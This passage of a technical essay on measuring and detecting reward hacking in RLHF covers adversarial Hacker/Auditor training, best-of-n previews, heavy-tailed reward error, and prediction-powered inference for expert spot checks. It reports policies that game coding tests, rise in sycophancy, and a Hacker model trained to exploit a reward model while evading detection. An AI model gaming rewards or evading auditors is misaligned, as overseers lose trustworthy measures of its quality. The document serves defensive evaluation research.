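In adversarial sampling, people or a second policy search for bad outputs that earn a high proxy reward. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) automates this search by training two models against each other. The Hacker is a language model that learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. The Auditor is a small classifier that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and learns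 to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from good answers.

Not every high-scoring answer from the Hacker is an exploit, so Beigi and colleagues select the training examples. Each prompt has one answer that people preferred and one they rejected. The difference between the reward model's activations on these two answers gives a direction that represents real improvement. A Hacker answer counts as a likely exploit if it outscores the preferred answer but its activations have moved in a different direction.

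The test of the Auditor used 500 genuine answers and 500 exploits, all with high rewards. The reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for the genuine answers and 0.89 for the exploits, so they were nearly useless for separating the two sets. GPT-4, reading only the text, gave averages of 0.78 and 0.34, and the Auditor gave 0.89 and 0.21.

Beigi and colleagues then used the Auditor during training to reduce the reward for suspicious answers. With Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of coding answers that gamed the tests from 3.8% to 56.9%. With the Auditor, the share was 18.4%, and slightly more answers passed held-out tests. GPT-4, not human experts, classified which answers gamed the tests. In a spot check, experts would have to confirm the cases the Hacker finds. Developers who add the Auditor to the reward should stop treating it as an independent check, because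 training then rewards the policy for passing it.

One confirmed exploit from a search like this shows that the reward model can be fooled and gives developers an example to train against. It does not show how often the policy fails in the same way, because the Hacker trains for a different objective. The Hacker's habits can also spread to other kinds of behavior. After it trained only on code gaming, its rate of sycophantic answers, which agree with the user at the expense of accuracy, rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Developers can infer little from that figure about the policy they intend to release.

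In principle, developers could weight the Hacker's outputs as in importance sampling, because they can calculate each output's probability under both models. But the Hacker isn't trained to cover every kind of failure the policy produces, so some weights could become extremely large. Developers can't calculate weights for human red-teamers, who try to provoke failures by hand, because nobody knows the probability that a person would think of a particular prompt.

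Angell and colleagues had a language model reword each harmful request 25 times. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective rewording raised the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4, a Microsoft model, from about 1 in a million to 19%. This shows that the model has a serious weakness, but the rate of harmful answers in use depends on how often people phrase the question that way, which the search cannot measure.

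The Auditor's test set has a similar limit, because half of its answers were exploits. On coding tasks, the Auditor misclassified 5–6% of both exploits and non-exploits. If exploits made up 1% of a policy's outputs, a detector with those error rates would raise about six false alarms for every real exploit it caught. To estimate the failure rate from the share of flagged outputs, developers need to label some of the flagged outputs and some of the unflagged ones.

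An adversarial search that finds no failures is weak evidence that none exist. If 400 random labels contain no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.75% on the failure rate. An adversarial search gives no such limit because its result depends on the searcher's skill. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, tested methods that search for inputs that make a very small model predict a particular token. Each target token had a probability between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000, measured with about 4 billion random inputs. The searches often found no such input and returned an estimate of zero, although one existed in every case.

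Beigi and colleagues found a related weakness in detection. An Auditor trained on sycophancy also detected padded answers fairly well, and vice versa. Transfer to or from code gaming was much weaker, in some cases little better than chance. A search that finds nothing may therefore have targeted the wrong kind of failure. Developers can roughly estimate a search's power by planting exploits and counting how many it finds, but this only tests it on exploits that somebody has already thought of.

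### Choosing a design

A random sample is usually good enough for estimating the average proxy–gold gap, and repeating the prompts saves more labels than stratifying. Neyman allocation or importance sampling can cut the labels needed to estimate the rate of a known failure by a factor of three or more when an automatic check can partly predict that failure. Estimating rates far below 1 in 1,000 requires altered models or weighted ensembles, with an automatic judge that experts have tested. An adversarial search is the best use of the experts' time if the developers want to know whether the proxy can be fooled at all.

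Every audit should include a random sample of all outputs, whatever its main design. This sample limits how large the sampling weights can get, and it stays comparable between checkpoints when developers change the flag or the policy learns to avoid it. It also reduces precision very little. In the earlier example, drawing 100 of the 400 labels at random and dividing the other 300 by Neyman allocation leaves the standard error at 0.23 points. If a new kind of failure affects 3% of outputs, those 100 labels have a 95% chance of including at least one case, even if the flag misses it entirely.

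## Checking the highest-scoring outputs

Developers can use the proxy score to find where the proxy is wrong. Training already generates and scores thousands of outputs, so developers can have experts label only the top 1%. These outputs show a large gap between proxy score and expert label even when nothing has gone wrong, because selecting for high scores also selects for outputs the proxy overrates (regressional Goodhart). Developers need to know the size of this effect before they can interpret the labels.

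### How much a high score overstates quality

Suppose again that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, p = g + z, with both parts normally distributed around zero. To find the gold score to expect at a given proxy score, write g as a multiple of p plus a remainder:

g = b × p + remainder

The remainder is uncorrelated with p if b = Cov(g, p) / Var(p). Because the noise is independent of g, Cov(g, p) = Var(g) and Var(p) = Var(g) + Var(z). With normal variables, a remainder that is uncorrelated with p is also independent of it, so it averages zero at every proxy score. The expected gold score is therefore b × p, which is the formula from Gao and colleagues given earlier. The rest of the score is noise:

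expected noise at score p = p × Var(z) / (Var(g) + Var(z))

If the noise and the gold score have equal variances, the proxy's standard deviation is √2 times that of the gold score. The top 1% of a normal distribution lies on average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, so the top 1% of outputs by proxy score average 3.77 gold standard deviations above the mean. On average, half of that excess is noise, so the proxy overstates the quality of these outputs by about 1.9 gold standard deviations. In a random sample, the noise averages out and there is no mean gap.

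Ten labels from the top 1% would be enough to estimate that gap to within about half a standard deviation. But the gap would be weak evidence of reward hacking, because this reward model is only noisy, and its top outputs are still 1.9 standard deviations better than average. Checking whether experts prefer the top-scoring outputs to ordinary ones, and by how much, is more useful.

Developers should rank outputs separately for each prompt. Otherwise, the top 1% may come mostly from prompts on which the reward model gives every answer a high score.

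### Best-of-n sampling as a preview

Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so the highest-scoring outputs at one checkpoint may resemble typical outputs at a later one. With the standard KL penalty, weighted by β, the optimal policy multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales the results to sum to 1. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) analyzes this policy assuming that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. By its formula, a policy with a KL divergence of only 1.3 draws about 63% of its outputs from the top tenth of the starting policy's outputs.

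Labeling a sample of the highest-scoring outputs can reveal a shortcut while it is still rare. Suppose the policy uses a shortcut in 0.5% of its outputs, and all of these score in the top 1%. A random sample of 200 outputs has a 63% chance of including at least one that uses the shortcut. Half of the top 1% use it, so a random sample of ten from that group has a 99.9% chance.

Best-of-n sampling gives a similar preview for each prompt. The current checkpoint writes n answers, and the developers keep the one with the highest proxy score. An expert then compares it blind with a randomly chosen answer to the same prompt. In the example with equal variances, the best of 100 answers has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average gold score of about 1.8. If the experts see no improvement, further training against the same reward model probably won't improve the answers much either. With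 200 prompts and n = 64, the policy writes 12,800 answers, but the experts make only 200 comparisons.

Labels spread over many ranks can show how quality changes with n. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write the expected quality of the selected answer as an average over score percentiles:

expected quality at n = ∫ Q(u) × n × uⁿ⁻¹ du, for u from 0 to 1

Here Q(u) is the average quality of answers at percentile u of their prompt's scores. The factor n × uⁿ⁻¹ shifts weight toward the highest-scoring answers as n grows. At n = 64, almost half of the weight lies above the 99th percentile. The formula lets us use one labeled pool of answers to estimate quality for every n up to the size of the pool. It also implies that quality can fall as n grows only if Q decreases somewhere.

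Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning change the policy differently. Best-of-n sampling has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.2 for n = 64. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence to reach the same gold score. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning started with a larger proxy–gold gap and later reached a higher peak gold score. A best-of-n preview is therefore a rough forecast for the checkpoint that reaches the same average proxy score.

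No known study has measured how much earlier a top sample or a best-of-n check gives warning than a random sample. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, give reasons to expect this lead time to vary. They recorded 325 training runs in which small models worked on programming problems that contained a known loophole, and noted when at least half of the outputs first exploited it. Models that exploited the loophole more often before training sometimes took substantially longer to reach that point than models that had exploited it less. The order of the prompts, the number of answers per prompt and the learning rate also affected the timing. Even when they used five complete runs of a recipe to predict the median timing in five other runs of the same recipe, the average error was 24%.

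In one of their environments, models could pass the visible tests with faulty code or by hard-coding the expected answers. Hard-coding was much rarer at first but eventually dominated. A preview can show that the reward model favors a shortcut without showing when the policy will adopt it. A preview can also miss a shortcut. Best-of-64 sampling will almost never find a behavior that occurs once in a million answers, but reinforcement learning may reach it through many small steps.

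### How accurate reward models are at high scores

The derivation assumed that the noise is equally large at every level of quality, but real reward models often judge good answers less reliably. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic reported this early on in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Their reward models, which they call preference models, became less accurate when both answers in a pair scored above a threshold, and accuracy kept falling as the threshold rose. One of these models agreed with people on 74% of comparisons between answers from the initial model, 70% between answers chosen by best-of-n sampling (usually with n = 16), and 67% between answers from models trained with reinforcement learning.

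Bai and colleagues give three reasons for the lower accuracy at high scores: good answers are harder to tell apart, the training data contain fewer of them, and two high-scoring answers usually have similar scores. A well-calibrated model should be right only about half the time when two answers score almost the same, so the last reason alone would not indicate a fault in the model. To test for a fault, developers can compare the observed accuracy with the accuracy that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts from the score differences.

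In another experiment, which avoids this problem, they split their comparisons into halves, trained a preference model on each, and trained a policy against only one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples, after which the model used in training gave higher scores. This comparison can understate the gap between the reward and its target, since two models trained on similar data may share mistakes. Crowdworkers' choices between saved policies also fell short of the preference model's predictions, partly because the workers' conversations differed from the training prompts.

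Zhang and colleagues calculated how much it matters when a reward model misranks the best answers. They compared a perfect reward model with ones that reverse the order of the best or worst answers, and measured how often the trained policy would beat the starting one. Errors among the worst answers did little harm. A reward model that ranked only the top 10% of answers correctly came close to the best possible result at moderate KL divergence.

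The harm from errors at the top depends on how bad the wrongly favored answers are. If a reward model reverses the order of the top half, their formula gives a win rate that rises from 50% to about 63% and then falls back toward 50%. If it reverses only the top tenth, the win rate cannot end below 90%, because even the worst answers in that group are very good. The win rate therefore declines seriously only if the reward model gives top scores to mediocre or bad answers.

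In their experiments, the proxy was a rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that one language model wrote for each prompt and another used to check the answers. The rubrics agreed with the gold judge on only 40% of pairs from a strong model, compared with 66% of pairs from a weaker one. Ties counted as errors, which probably lowered the strong model's figure more, because two strong answers often meet the same criteria. Zhang and colleagues then refined the rubrics by asking what distinguished the two answers in pairs of very good ones, which raised agreement on the strong pairs to as much as 49%. On medical questions, a policy trained with the best refined rubrics beat a stronger reference model 34% of the time, compared with 22% for the original rubrics, and its quality took longer to decline. The gold judge was GPT-4.1, which had also written the rubrics, so the experiment doesn't show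 how far experts would agree with them.

Unusual answers may be part of the explanation. *Fixing the Broken Compass* (2025) found that the highest-scoring wrong answers were usually ones the policy rarely gave, and that common wrong answers seldom scored highest. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Correct answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more, so wrong answers could make up most of the highest-scoring ones. In some cases, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew.

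Such failures do not always occur. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers per prompt and known correct solutions. The top-scoring eighth of answers was correct less often than the average answer in only six of the 65 combinations of model and task, all of which involved writing code. With the reward model Nemotron-340B, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs did 7.6 percentage points worse than choosing one at random.

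They also tested whether labels from the top eighth could predict where a lower n would improve results. The predictions were very good, but ordinary ranking accuracy over all answers did about as well. A measure that used only the spread of the scores, with no labels, did worse than chance. In this setting, the labels were essential, but taking them only from the top had no clear benefit.

### Heavy-tailed error

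Two reward models can be equally accurate on average and behave very differently at the top. Suppose one has normal noise with the same variance as the gold score. The other is exactly right on 99% of outputs and adds 10 gold standard deviations to the rest, regardless of their quality. Its errors have almost the same variance, and both proxies have a correlation of 0.71 with the gold score. These are the average gold scores, in standard deviations above the mean:

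| Outputs labeled | Normal noise | Rare large errors |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0 | 0 |
| Top 10% by proxy score | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| Top 1% by proxy score | 1.9 | 0 |

The second reward model looks better than the first until experts label its highest-scoring 1% of outputs, all of which the model scored too high. The proxy–gold gap in that 1% is 10 standard deviations, compared with 1.9 for the first model, even though the second model's mean gap over all outputs is only 0.1.

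Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, study heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error above a given size falls more slowly than any exponential as that size increases. If the proxy score is the sum of a heavy-tailed error and a light-tailed gold score, a very high proxy score is most likely due to one huge error. They prove that if the error and the gold score are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the average gold score of outputs above a proxy threshold returns to the overall average as the threshold rises. If the error is independent and has a sufficiently light tail, as normal noise does, the average gold score of those outputs keeps rising without limit, provided that gold scores have no upper bound.

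Heavy tails also make KL divergence a poor guide to when to run a check. Suppose an output with a starting probability of 1 in 100,000 gets a reward of 1,000. A policy that produces it 1% of the time raises its average reward by 10 points, with a KL divergence of only about 0.06. A check of the highest-scoring outputs would find it immediately.

Kwa and colleagues found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for chatbot-written text were roughly normally distributed, although one model's result on random text was ambiguous. When they searched for text with extreme scores, they found only modest rewards on extremely improbable text. If a policy produced the best example 1% of the time, its KL divergence would exceed 13, but its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. However, they could search only a tiny part of all possible text, and both models are small and old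 by current standards.

Even light-tailed error can make high scores misleading if its size depends on quality. Suppose the noise is large for mediocre outputs and zero for very good and very bad ones. Mediocre outputs then get nearly all the highest scores, and gold quality stops rising. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw gold quality fall. Gui and colleagues simulated noise that was largest for the worst outputs, and selecting by score eventually gave worse results than choosing at random. One reward model that failed in this series still ranked 83% of pairs correctly.

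When experts find no problem in the highest-scoring outputs, that result covers only the range they examined. In simulations with the heavy-tailed Student's t distribution, quality clearly rose and then fell within 512 samples when the tails were heaviest. With milder tails it was still rising at 512, although in theory it must eventually fall. A fault that affects only the top 0.1% of answers to each prompt can change the win rate of best-of-16 sampling by at most 1.6 percentage points, but that of best-of-1,000 sampling by up to 63.

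### Comparing the same score band across checkpoints

The range of scores in the top 1% changes during training. In the example with equal variances, suppose training makes high-scoring outputs more likely and raises the average proxy score by 1. The top 1% then scores 4.8 on average instead of 3.8, and the gap among those outputs widens from 1.9 to 2.4. Outputs with any given proxy score are still exactly as good as before. The gap widens only because the top 1% now has higher scores, and the proxy overstates quality more at higher scores.

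Developers can check whether the relation between score and quality has changed by labeling outputs from the same score band at each checkpoint. This works because the formula for the optimal policy multiplies the probabilities of any two outputs with the same score by the same factor, so for each prompt the mix of outputs at that score stays the same. Best-of-n sampling also preserves this mix. If the gap within a band widens during training, the outputs now reaching that score are worse than earlier ones, which suggests that the policy has learned a shortcut. A narrower gap means that the outputs have become better.

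Suppose the band contains answers with a 90–95% chance of beating the reference, as predicted by the reward model. Experts prefer 80 of 100 such answers at the first checkpoint and 65 of 100 at the fifth. Both figures include the expected selection error, so it cannot explain the 15-point fall, which is about 2.4 standard errors.

The comparison requires a frozen reward model and the same prompts, with similar numbers of answers from each prompt in the band. Early in training, few answers may score high enough, but developers can fill the band by sampling many answers per prompt. Experts should judge the old and new answers together, as in any measurement of drift.

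For some faults, checking the highest-scoring outputs works no better than checking random ones. If a reward model ignores invented citations, they may be equally common at every score, and labeling 100 top-scoring outputs will find no more of them than labeling 100 random outputs. If it penalizes them slightly, they will be rarer among the top scorers. Checking only top scorers also misses good answers that the reward model wrongly scores low. Developers can label both kinds of sample with little loss of precision, since moving 50 of 200 labels from the random sample to the top scorers raises the standard error of the overall win rate only from 3.5 to 4.1 points.

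Late in training, most outputs may score as high as the top 1% once did, and a random sample will then show the same problems as the highest-scoring outputs. Bai and colleagues found that their policy's typical harmlessness scores had reached the upper end of those in the preference model's training data. Earlier in the project, many policies had answered any remotely sensitive question by urging the user to seek therapy or other professional help, a problem that reading a few ordinary answers would have revealed.

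With a pass-or-fail reward, there may be no distinct top group at any stage. In the environments Deng and colleagues used, a program earned full reward either by solving the problem or by exploiting the loophole. The score cannot distinguish the two, so experts would need to label a random sample of the programs that passed.

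## Combining many proxy scores with few human labels

Experts may have time to label only 200 outputs from a checkpoint, but the reward model can easily score another 20,000. The average of those scores is a biased estimate of quality, but developers can use the scores to make the estimate from the expert labels more precise. The gain in precision depends on how strongly the scores correlate with the labels, so it shrinks as the policy learns to exploit the reward model.

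### The basic correction

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which statisticians introduced in 2023, has two steps. Developers average the proxy score over a large number N of unlabeled outputs, then subtract the proxy's average error on the n outputs that experts labeled:

estimated gold average = (1/N) × Σ p̃ⱼ − (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − gᵢ)

Here p̃ⱼ is the proxy score of unlabeled output j. The second term is the estimated proxy–gold gap, so developers who run spot checks already have the correction. If the proxy overrates the policy by 10 points on average, the first term is 10 points too high and the second removes the excess. The correction works even with a poor proxy, as long as both sets of outputs are random samples from the same checkpoint.

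The variance of the estimate is Var(p)/N + Var(p − g)/n. With many unlabeled outputs, the first term is negligible, and the method helps only if the proxy's errors vary less than the gold labels do. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the estimate can be less precise than one from the gold labels alone if Var(p) is more than twice Cov(p, g). If the proxy scores vary as much as the gold labels, this happens when the correlation between the two is below one half.

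### Tuning the correction

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solved this problem by adding a weight λ:

estimated gold average = ḡ + λ × (P − p̄)

Here ḡ and p̄ are the average gold and proxy scores of the labeled outputs, and P is the average proxy score of the unlabeled ones. If the labeled outputs happen to have lower proxy scores than the rest, their gold scores are probably a little low too, and the formula raises the estimate. With λ = 0 the formula ignores the proxy, and with λ = 1 it is the basic correction. The variance is smallest at:

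λ = Cov(g, p) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(p))

When N is much larger than n, this is the slope of a regression of gold scores on proxy scores. The proxy then accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in the gold labels, where ρ is the correlation between the two, and only the rest contributes to the error:

variance ≈ Var(g) × (1 − ρ²) / n

| Correlation ρ | Labels needed for the same precision | Number of ordinary labels that 200 labels are worth |
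|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 19% | 1,053 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 392 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 267 |
| 0.3 | 91% | 220 |

The formula holds for large samples. Developers have to estimate λ from the same labels, and with only a few dozen labels this adds some error that the formula omits. The interval is also valid only if the number of labels was fixed in advance, so developers who might stop early need a different kind of interval.

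When the aim is only to estimate the gold average, the proxy can be a raw reward score on a different scale from the gold labels, because λ rescales it. λ can also be negative, so even a proxy that tends to rank outputs backwards can reduce the number of labels needed.

### A worked example

At the fourth checkpoint of the earlier invented run, the reward model predicted a win rate of 74% on the 200 labeled answers, but the experts preferred the new answers 64% of the time. Suppose the developers also score 20,000 more answers from that checkpoint and find an average predicted win rate of 71%. The basic correction subtracts the 10-point gap found on the labeled answers, which gives 71 − 10 = 61%.

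For the tuned version, suppose the predictions and labels have a correlation of 0.7 and standard deviations of 42 and 48 points, respectively. Then λ is 0.79, and the estimate is 64 + 0.79 × (71 − 74) = 61.6%. Its standard error is 2.4 points, compared with 3.4 for the labels alone. Matching that precision without the predictions would take about 390 labels.

The estimate of the gap also improves. The average of 20,000 proxy scores has almost no sampling error, so subtracting 61.6% from 71% gives a gap of 9.4 points, also with a standard error of 2.4 points.

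Now suppose that by the fifth checkpoint the policy has learned to exploit the reward model, and the correlation has dropped to 0.3. These are the standard errors of the estimated win rate, in percentage points, with 200 labels each time:

| Method | Fourth checkpoint (ρ = 0.7) | Fifth checkpoint (ρ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Basic correction | 2.5 | 3.6 |
| Tuned correction | 2.4 | 3.3 |

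At the fifth checkpoint the basic correction is worse than ignoring the reward model, and the tuned one is hardly better.

There are two reasons to expect such a drop. Bad answers that use a shortcut now get high scores, so a high score is weaker evidence of quality. Training also pushes most scores into a narrow range near the top, which leaves less variation in scores to correlate with the labels. Bai and colleagues measured a drop in accuracy from 74% to 67%, which suggests how large the effect can be. If half of the answers win and errors in both directions are equally common, the correlation is twice the accuracy minus 1. It would then have dropped from 0.48 to 0.34, and the share of labels needed would have risen from 77% to 88%.

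The tuned estimate becomes less precise as the proxy gets worse, but its 95% interval still contains the true value about 95% of the time, because the interval's validity doesn't depend on the proxy being good. The correlation between proxy scores and human labels is also worth tracking. Two hundred labels are enough to estimate it to within roughly 0.1, so a drop from 0.7 to 0.3 would be obvious.

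This guarantee requires fresh, randomly chosen labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues assume that the labeled and unlabeled outputs come from the same distribution and that the model producing the scores is fixed. If developers retrain the reward model on the expert labels and then reuse those labels for the correction, the model will fit these outputs better than others, so the measured gap will be too small and the estimated quality too high. To avoid this, they need to hold out some labels from retraining or collect new ones.

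### Reusing an old correction

Correcting a new checkpoint's proxy scores with the previous checkpoint's gap saves expert time, but it assumes that the gap has not drifted, which is what the spot check is meant to test. In the invented run, subtracting the fourth checkpoint's gap of 10 points from the fifth checkpoint's proxy average of 80% gives 70%, but the experts' figure was 62%. Quality would appear to have risen by 6 points when the expert labels showed a 2-point fall. Scoring more outputs with the proxy would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

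For pass-or-fail labels there is a subtler version of this mistake. Suppose a judge passes a share t of good outputs and a share f of bad ones. Its overall pass rate is t × quality + f × (1 − quality), where quality is the share of good outputs. Solving for quality gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of screening tests:

quality = (pass rate − f) / (t − f)

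Training can change the judge's error rates t and f, so measuring them once may not be enough. Suppose 60% of outputs are good at each of two checkpoints. At the first, the judge passes 95% of good outputs and 20% of bad ones. Its pass rate is 65%, and the formula correctly gives 60%. The policy then learns to write bad outputs that the judge passes 80% of the time, which raises the pass rate to 89%. With the old error rates, the formula gives 92%. Subtracting the old gap of 5 points gives 84%. Both corrections show a large improvement, although the outputs are no better than before.

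The Rogan–Gladen estimate does worse here because it divides the unexplained rise in the pass rate by t − f, which is 0.75. A smaller difference would magnify the error more. Fiedler shows that any method that reuses a judge's error rates in this way has the same problem, including PPI++ if one adapts it to share labels between models.

Fiedler showed this on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, which have known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Gemma came out 12.7 points behind on the judge's raw verdicts and 33 points behind on the Rogan–Gladen estimate with shared error rates (95% interval 19 to 49 points). In mathematics, the two models were almost equally accurate and the judge's error rates did not clearly differ between them, but the shared correction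 still gave a false difference of 8.9 points.

Developers can safely reuse λ because the tuned estimate is unbiased for any fixed value. An outdated λ only makes the estimate less precise.

### Adding a second judge

A second judge that plays no part in training may stay correlated with the gold labels for longer, because the policy gets no reward for exploiting its errors. Developers can replace the reward model's score in the formula with the second judge's score, or use both by regressing the gold labels on the two scores. If they use both, R², the share of variance that the scores explain together, replaces ρ². Suppose the reward model's correlation with the gold labels has fallen to 0.3, the second judge's is 0.6, and the two scores' correlation with each other is 0.2. Then R² is 0.39, so developers need 61% as many labels as they would without any automatic scores. With the second judge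 alone they would need 64%, so nearly all of the reduction comes from that judge.

The saving is smaller if both judges make the same mistakes. A policy that learns to pad its answers will get inflated scores from any judge that favors long answers, even one that wasn't used for the reward. Agreement between judges therefore can't replace expert labels. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied how much the errors of LLM judges overlap, and its methods for filtering and selecting judges still needed about 100 trusted labels.

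Without expert labels, the choice of judge adds the kind of error noted earlier, which more test items cannot remove. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) also shows this. With PPI, the experts' labels correct each judge's bias, so switching judges changes the width of the interval but not the quantity it estimates. Like the Auditor described earlier, the second judge loses its advantage if developers add it to the reward. It also loses its advantage if they use it to choose which checkpoint to keep.

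Sometimes the scores are informative only for certain outputs. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (Xu and Sun, 2026) gives an example in which the predictions rise with the true values in one half of the data and fall in the other. The overall correlation is zero, so PPI++ doesn't reduce the variance. Using the predictions from only one half reduces it by up to 16%. A reward model that scores short answers well and long ones badly could cause a similar problem. Developers could then use a separate λ for each group of answers.

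### The factor-of-two limit

A judge can agree with experts on almost every output and still save few expert labels. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for pass-or-fail scores no unbiased method can reduce the number of randomly sampled labels by more than a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the expert labels, so no such method can beat PPI++. They also prove that if the judge agrees with the expert labels at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at best halve the number of labels needed.

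Suppose a model fails on 10 outputs in 1,000 and the judge also makes 10 mistakes. The most useful judge with that many mistakes catches all 10 failures and wrongly flags 10 good outputs. Half of its flags are false alarms, ρ² is 0.495, and developers still need about half as many labels as they would without the judge. A judge that passed every output would also make only 10 mistakes. It would agree with the experts 99% of the time but would not reduce the number of labels needed.

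The condition does not hold for a policy that wins 62% of its comparisons if the judge agrees with experts 80% of the time. Even then, the judge usually reduces the number of labels needed only modestly. At a win rate near 50%, with errors equally common in both directions, agreement has to exceed 85% to halve that number. Late in training, when the policy beats its reference answers at least 90% of the time, few judges will agree with experts often enough to avoid the limit.

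Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest factor by which a model judge could reduce the number of human labels needed on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot answers, GPT-4 as judge came close to a factor of two for some models but never reached it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, judges giving yes-or-no verdicts exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B, and the factor was often far lower. Using the judge's probabilities instead consistently raised the factor. With probabilities from Llama-3.1-405B, it was slightly above two for Llama-3-70B, which was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

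Larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when developers have plenty of data to train a specialized judge. If the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to eight. This may apply to a developer who trains a small model and judges it with a much larger one. The theorem also doesn't cover choosing which outputs to label instead of sampling them uniformly. However, when Dorner and colleagues added PPI to stratified sampling, it rarely saved more than half of the labels that stratified sampling needed alone.

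### Spending a fixed budget

Automatic scores are cheap but not free, so developers with a fixed budget must decide how many outputs to score and which of them to send to experts. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derive the best choice. The judge scores every sampled output, and an expert labels output i with probability πᵢ. Each output contributes its proxy score, and each labeled output also contributes a weighted correction:

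estimated gold average = average of [pᵢ + (gᵢ − pᵢ)/πᵢ if labeled, or pᵢ if not]

The simplest plan labels every output with the same probability. For a proxy that the developers have already calibrated to the gold labels, the formula for the best probability reduces to:

π = √( (cost of a score / cost of a label) × (1 − ρ²)/ρ² )

Suppose a label costs 1,000 times as much as a score, and the whole budget would buy 100 labels. If the correlation between scores and labels is 0.7, the best plan is to score about 3,000 outputs and label 97 of them (3.2%). This lowers the standard error of the win rate from 4.8 to 3.5 points. If the correlation is 0.3, the best plan is to score about 1,000 outputs and label 10% of them, but the standard error hardly improves. If the proxy's mean squared error is close to or above the variance of the gold labels, the best plan is to drop the proxy and spend the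 whole budget on labels.

Active inference varies πᵢ, the probability that experts label output i. The best πᵢ is proportional to the square root of the proxy's expected squared error on that output, up to a maximum of 1, for much the same reason as in Neyman allocation. Suppose the judge's expected squared error is 0.01 on the 80% of outputs where it is almost certain, and 0.25 on the 20% where it can only guess. The best labeling rate for the second group is then five times the rate for the first, and the correction needs 56% as many labels as it would under uniform sampling to reach the same precision.

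Angelopoulos and colleagues tested both plans on comparisons between GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 from Chatbot Arena. They set the sampling rules using comparisons between other models. The active plan needed about 40% of the budget that labels alone required to bring the typical error down to 5 points. However, majority votes from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash stood in for the expensive labels, so the 40% figure reflects how well one language model predicts another. On a question-answering dataset with human labels, the active plan did only slightly better than uniform sampling, because the judge's estimated uncertainty varied little between questions. A plan given the judge's true errors often did much better, so more accurate uncertainty estimates could increase the savings.

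A spot-check program can take its sampling rule from the previous checkpoint, though it loses some precision if the rule is out of date. The larger risk is that the judge is confident about the very answers that exploit it. Every output therefore needs a minimum probability of being labeled, as in importance sampling.

In *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied a related problem, in which a platform uses earlier votes to decide which models people should compare next. They prove that some random sampling must continue as long as the judge is imperfect, though less is needed with a better judge. In their synthetic experiments, the method cut evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

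### Tests on human labels and rival methods

In tests with real human labels, proxy scores have given a useful but moderate reduction in the number of labels needed. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, estimated how many of a shopping search engine's top four results were relevant. With 30 human annotations, the standard error was 4.45 points. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's judgments on 60,000 queries lowered it to 3.50, which would take about 48 human annotations alone. The cheaper Claude 3 Haiku lowered it to 3.86, for $79 instead of $946. Most of that spending was unnecessary, because 3,000 judged queries gave nearly the same standard error as 60,000.

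Divekar also used the method to rank three versions of a search system in commercial use, with 100 labels that human experts produced in two hours. The judge's corrected scores separated the versions, which its uncorrected scores could not do, and a live test with customers confirmed the ranking. None of these systems changed during the evaluation, and none had been trained against the judge.

A proxy score's usefulness for measuring drift depends on how closely its changes correlate with changes in the human score. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) works this out for comparisons between translation systems and tests it on human ratings from six datasets. When two systems translate the same texts, the share of human labels that an automatic metric saves is about the squared correlation between the human and automatic score differences, so a metric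 with a squared correlation of 0.4 saves about 40% of the labels. In a spot check with repeated prompts, a reward model's scores might reflect which prompts are hard but be a poor guide to which answers have become worse. Such scores would help estimate the level of quality but do little to measure drift. The paper also offers a permutation test for samples too small for the usual normal approximation, although the test requires the score differences to be distributed symmetrically.

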